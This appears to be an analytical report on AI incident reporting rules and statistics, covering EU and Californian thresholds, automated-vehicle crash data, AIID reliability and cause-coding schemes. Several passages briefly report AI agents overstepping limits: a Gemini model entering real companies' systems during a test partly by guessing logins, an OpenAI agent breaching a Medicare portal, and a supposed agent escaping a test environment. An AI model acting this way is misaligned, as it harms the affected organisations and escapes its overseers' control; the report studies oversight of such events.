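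OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. So the European reporting threshold, or at least OpenAI's caution about it, led to a regulator's involvement, while the Californian threshold did not.

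In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The obstacle is that the Act defines a serious incident by its result. Fischer and Presta, who cite their article, say that the definition arguably excludes even the Hugging Face attack, which killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

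The Act's wording also causes difficulty because it defines a serious incident as something that happens with an AI system, whereas Article 55 regulates models. A model that escapes during an internal test may not yet be part of any product. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts doubt how far the EU's powers extend when a test affects real-world systems. One case behind that doubt involved a Google Gemini model that entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details.

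Reporting already looks uneven. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

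A reporting threshold based on results is a poor way to find structural causes, because results depend partly on luck. Suppose an AI agent escapes from the same badly isolated test environment on two occasions. In the first escape, it shuts down a hospital's network. In the second, an engineer happens to be watching and stops the agent after ten minutes. The organisational conditions are identical, and an investigator could learn about as much from either escape, but the company clearly has to report only the first.

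### Third case: a shorter safety evaluation

A hypothetical developer usually gives its safety team three weeks to evaluate a model before release. When a competitor announces a launch date, managers cut the evaluation to one week. The company releases the model, and nothing visibly goes wrong.

Of the three cases, this one has the most obvious structural cause, but no reporting rule clearly covers it. Neither EU duty applies without a harmful result, and none of California's four types of incident has occurred. The federal definition of a near miss comes closest, since cutting the evaluation was arguably an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. But the practices are about what agents do, and applying them to a manager's scheduling decision would stretch their meaning.

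Signatories of the EU Code must write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how they manage severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for those risks. Providers must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe in the framework who holds them. They must also give those people appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

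This is the closest the current rules come to regulating structural causes directly. A regulator could ask who approved the shorter evaluation, whether the person responsible for assurance objected, and what happened next. The Commission's analysis lists staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power as resources. It does not list time, though a lawyer could argue that giving the same team one week amounts to a cut in staff.

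California's law also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the invented developer had promised three weeks of testing in its framework, the cut would be a breach even if no harm resulted. If it had promised only "appropriate" testing, it could easily argue that it had complied. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so they have an incentive to avoid numbers. A breach of a framework is not an incident that starts a reporting deadline, so an authority would probably learn of it only through an inspection, a request for documents or an employee who spoke up.

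### The argument for narrow thresholds

The companies that would have to file the reports have a reasonable case against broader rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes that case in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The paper warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones, and that vague definitions would lead each company to report different things, making the data hard to compare. It recommends leaving near misses and precursors to voluntary channels, and argues that companies would limit what they share there if taking part could trigger a legal duty to report.

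Volume is a bigger concern under some rules than others. Article 73 will eventually cover every provider of a high-risk system in the EU, and reports of every near miss could easily overwhelm a small national authority. SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies, but a developer that runs agents on a huge scale might still log thousands of blocked actions a week, and nobody would read a separate report on each. A monthly count by type, with full reports on the worst few, would be more manageable and would make patterns easier to see.

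The Forum also warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because they produce premature and unreliable reports. This is right, particularly for structural causes. An engineer can often find a faulty setting within a day, but learning why nobody reviewed it may take weeks of interviews. A company that must explain the cause within 72 hours will tend to blame the setting. But waiting for the full explanation has drawbacks too. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of the country's Medicare system, and it did so by emailing a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Article 73 sensibly allows a company to submit an incomplete report at once and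 a complete one later.

The proposal to leave near misses to voluntary channels is less convincing if the aim is to find structural causes. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member could tell the others about a flaw that a one-week evaluation had missed, but the agreement does not cover the decision to shorten the evaluation.

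## Judging whether a collection of reports shows a pattern

The usual first step in judging whether reports form a pattern is to count them and see whether the number is rising. A rising count can mean that a system has become more dangerous, but it can also mean that more people use it or have heard about the problem.

### What a count mixes together

The number of reports about a harm depends on the underlying risk (how often the harm happens per unit of use), on exposure (the amount of use), and on the chance that someone reports a harm once it has happened. Roughly, the three multiply:

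reports = risk per unit of use × exposure × chance of being reported

Suppose reports about a chatbot rise from 40 to 60 in a year while its users rise from 10 million to 30 million. The count has gone up by half, but the rate has fallen from 4 per million users to 2. These figures alone don't show how the risk changed, because the chance that an incident gets reported may also have changed. If that chance stayed the same, the risk halved. If it halved because journalists lost interest, the risk did not change. If it doubled because of a scandal, the risk fell by three-quarters.

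Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that without information about deployment, incident reports will probably lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

Waymo reported 69 crashes involving its driverless taxis in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*. From 2023 to 2026, its crash rate fell from 57 per million miles to fewer than six. The 2023 rate is probably based on few miles, so the true improvement may be smaller, but the count and the rate clearly moved in opposite directions.

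### Mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles

Road vehicles are the best place to study these problems, because US companies have had to report crashes involving automation since 2021, under a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in certain conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. Companies may have to report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

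Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves hitting a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle hit something.

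Under the order, journalists no longer choose which crashes are recorded, but some crashes are still more likely to be reported than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one whose cars do not. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

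The reporting threshold has also changed. Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency narrowed the rule to focus on the reports that had most informed its safety reviews, and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. The agency expects the paperwork to take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The change is sensible for an agency that uses the reports to choose which crashes to investigate, but it may cause a drop in reports after June 2025 that has nothing to do with safety.

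The order's largest gap is that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA states that it has not adjusted its figures for either.

A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, shows how much work it takes to turn these reports into a rate. The researchers started with 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged. They read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), 22% met that standard: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, ten involving Zoox and ten involving other companies. These counts don't show whether Cruise was safer than Waymo, because mileage was available only for Waymo.

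Sixty-four of Waymo's 89 crashes happened with no human supervising, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's overall rate was therefore 68% lower, but the gap varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The comparison may be a little unfair to Waymo, because the human figure includes only crashes that the police recorded, and drivers don't report every crash they should.

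CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that, despite this favourable result, the IIHS concluded that the federal monitoring system is inadequate for tracking a large-scale expansion of the technology. Most other AI products are in the same position as Cruise and Zoox in this study, since only the developer knows how many conversations a chatbot has held.

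### Comparing the AIID with California's collision reports

For most kinds of AI harm, researchers have only press-based collections such as the AIID. Self-driving cars are a rare exception because there is also a mandatory record, and in April 2026 Abraham and colleagues checked the AIID against it. One of them, Sean McGregor, wrote the AIID's founding paper, so the team had no obvious motive to make the database look bad.

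California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, and it penalizes those that don't. Abraham and colleagues treated these collision reports as the closest available approximation to the truth. They took 75 self-driving incidents from the AIID, covered by 565 press reports, between July 2014 and February 2025. In the period both sources cover, the AIID has between zero and four incidents a month, while California's monthly total reaches 22.

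The first test was a correlation, which measures how closely two series move together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The result was 0.123. Squaring this shows that a straight-line relationship with one series would account for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, still too low to rule out chance.

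The second test used phases, an idea borrowed from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not wait for accurate case counts, so they classified the outbreak by stage and chose measures to match. The paper defines six phases for a type of AI incident. In this table, a "low" month is more than 0.3 standard deviations below the average, a "high" month is at least 0.3 standard deviations above it, and the trend covers three months.

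| Phase | Meaning | Rule for one month | Share of AIID months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | No incidents | 57% |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a very low rate | Low and rising | 0% |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Rising, at any level | 13% |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level and controls have not reduced it | High and not rising | 10% |
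| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls keep them fewer and milder | Middling and not rising | 20% |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild because controls work | Low and not rising | 0% |

The definitions and the rules don't match very well. A phase is supposed to describe a rate, but mileage figures cover only December 2020 to November 2024, so the classification relies on raw counts for earlier years. Calling a month "mitigated" makes a claim about causes, but the rule applies that label to months with middling counts without checking whether anyone introduced a control.

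Abraham and colleagues applied the rules to each series separately and compared the results month by month. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months. Some agreement would happen by luck, so they used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts it. Given how often each phase appears in each series, chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7% of months. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

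(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa here is 0.062, so a researcher who knows the AIID's phase for a month can infer almost nothing about the phase in California's record.

The paper describes the overlap as "January 2019 – February 2025, 85 months", but those dates span only 74 months. The percentages fit 85, since 13 agreeing months out of 85 is 15.3%, so the dates are probably wrong. The mistake does not seem large enough to change the paper's unfavorable result for the AIID.

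Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the California series was never classified as having no occurrences, so those months could not match. A third of the other 39 months matched. The empty AIID months don't make the test unfair, because they can mislead someone into thinking nothing happened.

A better objection is that the two sources cover different things. California's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would mention, while the AIID includes incidents in other states and incidents involving Teslas under human supervision. A press archive could miss hundreds of bumps and still catch nearly every serious crash. The test shows that the AIID is a poor guide to how often self-driving cars collide, but it doesn't measure how many serious crashes the AIID misses.

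The two records can move in opposite directions. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the state record then dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average level of self-driving incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was not statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a spike in media coverage. A regulator watching only the AIID could have thought the suspension had not reduced incidents.

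Abraham and colleagues also tried to correct the AIID figures for exposure. In the four years with mileage data, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the AIID gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count stayed flat while the rate drifted down, which they take as a sign that fleet growth, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant either, and the calculation divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone.

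### The argument for expert panels

Since the statistics could not recover the phases from AIID data alone, the paper proposes that expert panels declare them. The panels would use the incident data, the statistical tools, and their own knowledge of the technology and where companies have deployed it.

One argument for this is that people already make such declarations informally. In an AIID blog post, Atherton wrote, "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model." Four days later, a Guardian headline said that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. If newspapers are going to treat a blog post as a study, it would be better for a panel to make the judgement carefully and publish its reasons.

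The evidence that a panel would succeed is weaker. Abraham and colleagues read the AIID entries themselves instead of convening a panel. They removed the Tesla incidents and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's expansion there, marked by a crash in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. They report that these events helped to identify the period of greatest risk in the state record. But they had already analysed that record, so this was not a blind test. A fairer test would give the AIID entries to experts who had never seen California's figures.

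The paper also assumes that safety will rarely get worse while a deployment stays the same, because "every profit-seeking solution developer avoids making their cars more dangerous". But commercial pressure sometimes makes cars less safe, as it seems to have done before the Uber crash of 2018. A panel that began from this assumption could miss structural causes, because it would attribute a rise in crashes to extra miles and might never ask whether a company had cut its testing. The paper accepts that its method identified changes in deployment and not in underlying risk.

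### Deepfakes, where nobody knows the exposure

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) are a harder case because no authority counts them and their makers are often anonymous. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025. To approximate exposure, they counted the stars (a kind of bookmark) that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to account for press attention.

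After these adjustments, the series jumps in March 2022 and stays at the higher level for all 43 remaining months. The raw count did not surge until 2023, so a simple tally would have shown the change about a year late. Changing the model's settings can move the jump by several months, but a jump nearly always appears. The paper classifies deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated.

The adjusted risk is reliable only to the extent that GitHub stars reflect how much the programs are used. Between February and September 2025 the AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period the paper examined, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the programs had collected so many more stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had eased or the stars had only grown faster than the incidents. Stars are a weak measure of use, since a person can star a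 program and never run it, or make thousands of fakes with a commercial app that isn't on GitHub.

The label came partly from human judgement. The six-phase rules classified deepfakes since 2022 as endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues changed "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because nobody has shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. This reasonable correction relied on knowledge that is not in the counts.

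The paper is less cautious about one possible cause, a change in TikTok's policy in August 2020. It credits the change with a large, statistically significant fall in risk, and concludes that measures work when they reach a platform that many people depend on. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison used three months on either side of the change, when the AIID was gaining about one deepfake incident every four months, so one or two incidents could have produced the whole effect.

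### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for much longer. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recount in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that US drug companies have had to report adverse reactions since 1962, and that doctors and patients can now also report them. These reports do not show how many people took a drug without trouble. Gailmard and colleagues also note that voluntary systems can miss many events even when the law protects people who report.

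Analysts who lack an exposure figure can look at the mix of reports instead. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal. Analysts often look more closely once the ratio reaches about 2.

The same method works for chatbots. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about chatbot A, 30 of which concern self-harm, and 1,800 reports about all other chatbots, 60 of which concern self-harm.

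| | Self-harm reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 1,800 | 3.3% |

The ratio is 15 ÷ 3.3, or 4.5. It does not depend directly on how many people use chatbot A. If the number of users doubled and nothing else changed, reports of every kind would double and the share would still be 15%. The share would also stay the same if the chatbot became more famous and people became equally more likely to report every kind of fault.

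Publicity about one type of harm does not cancel out. Suppose a widely reported lawsuit had tripled the number of self-harm reports about chatbot A. Without the lawsuit, 10 of 180 reports would have been about self-harm, or 5.6%, and the ratio would be about 1.7. Chance also has a larger effect with so few reports. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.0 to 6.8 for the original ratio, but from about 0.9 to 3.2 for the corrected one, so chatbot A might be no different from the others.

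In practice, an analyst wouldn't know that publicity had tripled the reports. They could estimate the effect by comparing the weeks before and after the lawsuit, or by checking how many of the new reports describe events from long before it. They could also calculate how large the effect would have to be to explain the whole excess. In this example, publicity would have to multiply self-harm reports about chatbot A roughly fivefold. If it had only doubled them, the corrected ratio would be about 2.4, still high enough to deserve a closer look.

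Reports on unrelated subjects can also change the ratio. If a billing fault brought in 700 complaints about chatbot A, self-harm would make up 30 of 900 reports and the ratio would fall to exactly 1, although the chatbot was as dangerous as before. If the company fixed its other faults but not the self-harm problem, the ratio would rise. Editing rules also affect the ratio, because filing repeated cases as variants of one incident would shrink the self-harm total. The ratio is therefore suitable for deciding what to look at first, but not for ranking products by safety.

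### What a cluster leaves unexplained

A ratio of 4.5 would be a good reason to investigate chatbot A, and for a harm this serious even 1.7 might be enough. But very different explanations could produce 30 reports out of 200. The company may market the product to lonely teenagers, who are at greater risk whichever chatbot they use. Its safeguards may fail in long conversations, and managers may have put off the repair because long conversations bring in revenue. Or the app may have a prominent button for reporting self-harm. Only the second of these involves a faulty safeguard and a decision to leave it unrepaired.

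Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles are a real example of such a cluster. The robotaxi was stationary in 82 of the 186 crashes reported there in 2026 up to 5 October. Enrico cautions that the data are not enough to determine who was responsible, and describes one case in which a truck hit a robotaxi from behind while the robotaxi waited for a green light. Inattentive drivers could explain many of these crashes, but so could robotaxis stopping where other drivers don't expect them to, which might result from Waymo's choices about where to pick up passengers.

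Rates can help narrow the possibilities. The IIHS study found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is some evidence against the idea that the robotaxis stop unexpectedly, although the study covered 2021 to 2024 and the company has since expanded.

To go further, an investigator would need to know what happened in each crash and what the company had decided beforehand. The federal reports include a written description, the version of the automation, and whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for. These are the three fields that a company can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public data as confidential business information. The agency can still use them to choose crashes for further investigation, but outside researchers may have little more than the number of crashes.

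## Coding causes from reports written by outsiders

Most AI incidents are never investigated, so researchers who want to know why the harms happened usually have only press coverage. They read the articles and assign each incident one or more causes from a prepared list, a method social scientists call coding. Coding lets them compare hundreds of incidents, but it can reveal a structural cause only if the list includes that cause and a journalist reported it.

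### Three schemes for recording causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme, which supplied one of the labels in the AIID's entry for Robert Williams, has the most detailed technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for articles that leave out technical detail. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation, which the articles nearly always make clear. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses their labels, along with expert knowledge, to judge which methods the system used. Finally, the annotator searches by method for help in choosing the technical causes. One such cause is "generalization failure", which means roughly that a system did badly on cases unlike those it learned from.

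Every GMF label is either "known" or "potential". According to AI Incident Database's *GMF*, a known failure almost certainly contributed to the incident, and a potential one probably did. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of labels were only potential. Goals are easy to label, so the doubt lies mostly in the methods and causes. Assuming every goal label was known, only about 39% of the method and cause labels were.

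Marking doubt this way is the scheme's best feature, but the scheme also lets earlier guesses influence later ones. If annotators have blamed generalization failure for several face recognition errors, the next annotator sees that label before deciding. The scheme also covers only technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add perspectives from governance and human factors, but the AIID still calls the field "technical failure".

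The MIT causal taxonomy, which also appears in the Williams entry, is much coarser. It has labels only for the main cause (human, AI or other), intent, and timing before or after deployment. AI Incident Database defines deployment here as use by end users, not just by developers. A manager who cuts a safety evaluation short and an engineer who makes a coding error would therefore both count as human causes before deployment.

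The OECD's framework is a template for voluntary and legally required reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria from 88 candidates in four existing schemes and makes seven of them mandatory. One of the seven is the link between the AI system and the incident. The options are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. A reporter can choose several or add another.

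This framework lists inadequate monitoring only as an example of operator error, alongside lack of skill and incorrect configuration. If managers decided to leave a system unmonitored, their decision would therefore look like a mistake by the operator. Naming the organisation that developed or deployed the system is optional. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may need further guidelines for obtaining information about causes from people with privileged access.

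The European Commission's template for serious incidents is more open-ended. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it has companies report what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to a final report. A company could cite a faulty setting or a rushed release, but neither item prompts it to mention the release.

### One false alarm in five schemes

In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate its scheme for coding incidents involving children. The table below also includes the six mechanisms of harm that Hoffmann developed at CSET in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). Only the last row contains published codes. The codes in the other rows come from applying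 each scheme's definitions to the same facts, and another coder might choose differently.

| Scheme | Codes for the false alarm | Nearest place for an organisational cause |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: weapons detection (known). Technology: visual object detection (known). Failure: generalization failure (potential) | None |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; unintentional; post-deployment | "Human", without further detail |
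| OECD framework | Direct cause; perhaps also human error | Inadequate monitoring, as a form of operator error |
| CSET's six mechanisms | AI failure; perhaps also failure of human oversight | Failure of human oversight |
| Jiao and colleagues | General robustness and reliability failure | Inadequate oversight; governance noncompliance |

None of the five has a field for incentives, deadlines or staffing, and where oversight appears at all, it is as a broad category.

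Jiao and colleagues note that no human had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. If that is right, the missing check is a good candidate for a structural cause, because its absence makes every false alarm at the school more dangerous. They mention it in their description of the case, but their statistics leave it out because they count only one failure per incident. No code in the table would show whether the school, the police or the supplier omitted the check, or why.

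### Counting only the cause nearest the harm

Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor and the rest from the AIAAIC Repository and the AIID. Where the articles described several failures, the coders chose the one nearest the harm in the chain of events. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised this habit when they proposed the idea of structural risk.

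Human, organisational and deployment failures accounted for 779 incidents (59%), misuse for 297, technical failures of the model for 196, and privacy and data handling for 59. This breakdown is a useful corrective to GMF, whose annotators can choose only technical causes.

The categories within the largest group contain less information about organisations than the group's name suggests. The biggest, with 398 incidents, is "violation of contextual norms". One example is Snap's decision to put a chatbot in an app with many young users, where it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The code describes what was wrong with the product but not why Snap released it. Another 146 incidents involve overreliance or designs that make a system seem misleadingly human. Governance or regulatory noncompliance accounts for 227, which leaves only eight for inadequate oversight.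 The rule about proximal causes may explain why there are so few, since a lapse in oversight usually comes earlier in the chain of causes.

The evidence for governance noncompliance is sometimes solid. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, examined Amazon's conduct before taking action against it for keeping children's voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. In other cases the coders may have inferred a breach from a news story. The dataset doesn't record whether the information came from a regulator, a court or a journalist, so nobody can tell the observed breaches from the inferred ones.

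Two coders worked separately on a random 150 incidents, which let Jiao and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.67 for the failure codes, so the coders disagreed about a third as often as they would have by chance. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The coders agreed least on two distinctions, including the one between violating contextual norms and governance noncompliance. Both codes belong to the same group, so confusing them would not change that group's total of 779. The finding that model defects are a minority is therefore more reliable than the figure of 227.

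Li, Bickersteth and colleagues had earlier coded 499 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository in a similar way for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), but they could record several failures for each incident. They found that most incidents arose from how people used the systems, and that most harmed someone other than the user.

The coding instructions may partly explain the first finding. Li and colleagues define a failure broadly enough to include a system's creators and the society around it, but their coding table describes it as the "technical or user issue that most proximally contributed to the harm". This wording steers coders towards the software or its user and away from the company that released it. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not examine a system's components or controls using public data, so coders would have had to infer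 any organisational cause from the coverage.

The two coders trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. This doesn't show how often another pair of coders would reach the same answers. The coders also inferred some of the harms. When a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the coders couldn't tell from the articles whether this was the wrong decision, so they assumed the worst case.

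Other methods can trace causes further back. Sidhu and colleagues cite work by Simon Mylius that uses language models to build fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that could have produced a failure. This is a good way to generate hypotheses, but the models use the same articles, so a missed deadline that no journalist reported would appear in the tree only as a guess.

### What CSET could and could not see

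Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 AIID incidents. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is deployed. Hoffmann then checked the categories against a random sample of 200 incidents, allowing more than one mechanism for each.

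AI failure was the most common code, with 89 incidents. Hoffmann points out that these failures happen because existing methods of testing and risk management are not good enough, because companies do not apply them properly, or both. The first is a gap in engineering knowledge, while the second could result from a deadline or a small budget, but the code doesn't distinguish them. Hoffmann also lists wrongful arrests after false face matches as AI failures, although police rules on evidence are just as plausible a cause.

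One of the oversight cases concerns an English test for UK visa applicants. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition software to catch people who sat the test for others, and the software flagged 97% of recordings. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result. Hoffmann attributes the reviewers' decisions to a tendency to trust machines and anchor on their output, but says it is unclear whether the reviewers were experts or had any training. The psychological explanation is an inference, and poor training or heavy workloads could have produced the same decisions.

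The evidence is much better for NarxCare, a tool that gives US doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences follow the scores closely, and patients in real pain go without medication. Outsiders could identify this structural cause because it is written into law. They can often identify causes that lie in a published contract or a visible product design, but rarely those in a staffing plan.

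Hoffmann acknowledges that deciding whether a company intended a harm, ignored an obvious risk or failed to foresee it requires knowledge of the company's decisions that is "generally not available". Hoffmann treated such borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary, so the finding that most incidents are unintentional rests partly on an assumption. In another 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm.

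The study doesn't report how well different coders would agree on the six mechanisms. For CSET's older labels in the AIID, two annotators classified each incident independently, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*.

### The claim that 93% of incidents lacked basic governance

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) makes the boldest claim about organisations. It concludes that in more than 93% of incidents, the responsible organisation lacked monitoring systems, response plans, accountability structures and communication protocols. The study started with 1,365 AIID records and kept 480 incidents after removing those from before 2020 and those involving deliberate misuse, scams or copyright disputes. A program then searched the articles and database fields for signs that the organisation had followed the EU's AI Act and data protection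 law (GDPR) and NIST's voluntary risk management framework.

| Element expected before an incident | Incidents coded as lacking it | What counted as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | 99.6% | No rule in the paper's coding table |
| Internal detection | 95.0% | How the harm came to light |
| Incident response plan | 92.7% | Words about remediation or correction |
| Accountability structure | 91.5% | Words about responsibility or investigation |
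| Continuous monitoring | 90.6% | Signs of monitoring in the articles |
| Communication protocol | 90.6% | Words about disclosure or transparency |

The conclusion names the last four elements in the table, all of which are below 93%. The number probably came from the average of all six rows, which is 93.3%. "More than 90%" would have described the coding accurately.

The larger problem is that silence in a news report is not evidence of absence. If the program makes no mistakes, the share of incidents with evidence of a response plan depends on two things:

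share with evidence = share with a plan × chance that an article mentions it

Articles mention a response plan for 7.3% of companies. That could mean that one company in ten has a plan and articles mention 73% of those plans, or that every company has one and articles mention 7.3% of them. The second is plausible, since a reporter covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to add that the software company keeps an incident manual.

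The keywords also match the elements poorly. Words about correction describe what a company did after the harm, and a company can fix a fault it had not planned for. In the same study, 57.5% of incidents involved some form of recall, suspension or removal of the system.

The paper has a separate category for insufficient evidence but uses it unevenly. It puts 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applies in that category. But it counts incidents as noncompliant if they show no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act requires, as 77.1% do. That requirement covers hardly any systems yet, so most of the organisations involved had no duty to monitor. The 99.6% figure for impact assessments matches 478 of 480 incidents, so it seems to include 261 to which the GDPR did not apply.

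Mumtaz and colleagues consider the difference made by internal monitoring their most important finding. In the 24 incidents where an organisation detected the harm itself, it met the AI Act's monitoring requirement at least partly 87.5% of the time, compared with 5.3% when outsiders detected the harm. They caution that the 24 organisations may simply have been better run. The comparison is also partly circular. The program used the way an incident was detected as one of its two signs of monitoring, so an organisation that detected the harm itself was likely to score well.

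Mumtaz and colleagues say, fairly, that they are not making legal judgements and that missing public documentation weakens accountability whatever the reason for it. Their results are decent evidence that outsiders can seldom find out how an organisation prepared for failure. But a program applies the same rule every time, even when the rule is wrong, so its consistency does not show that its coding is accurate. They give no measure of agreement with human coders, and leave a comparison with expert judgements to future research.

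### How often companies respond

Companies could fill some of these gaps by explaining what went wrong. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged official responses from the developers and deployers of the systems involved. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 962 incidents and 4,743 articles, and found responses to only 48 incidents, or 5%. Among incidents added since tagging began, the rate was 5.8%. A response counts even if it only acknowledges the incident, so even fewer may explain the cause.

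Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. There was tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post.

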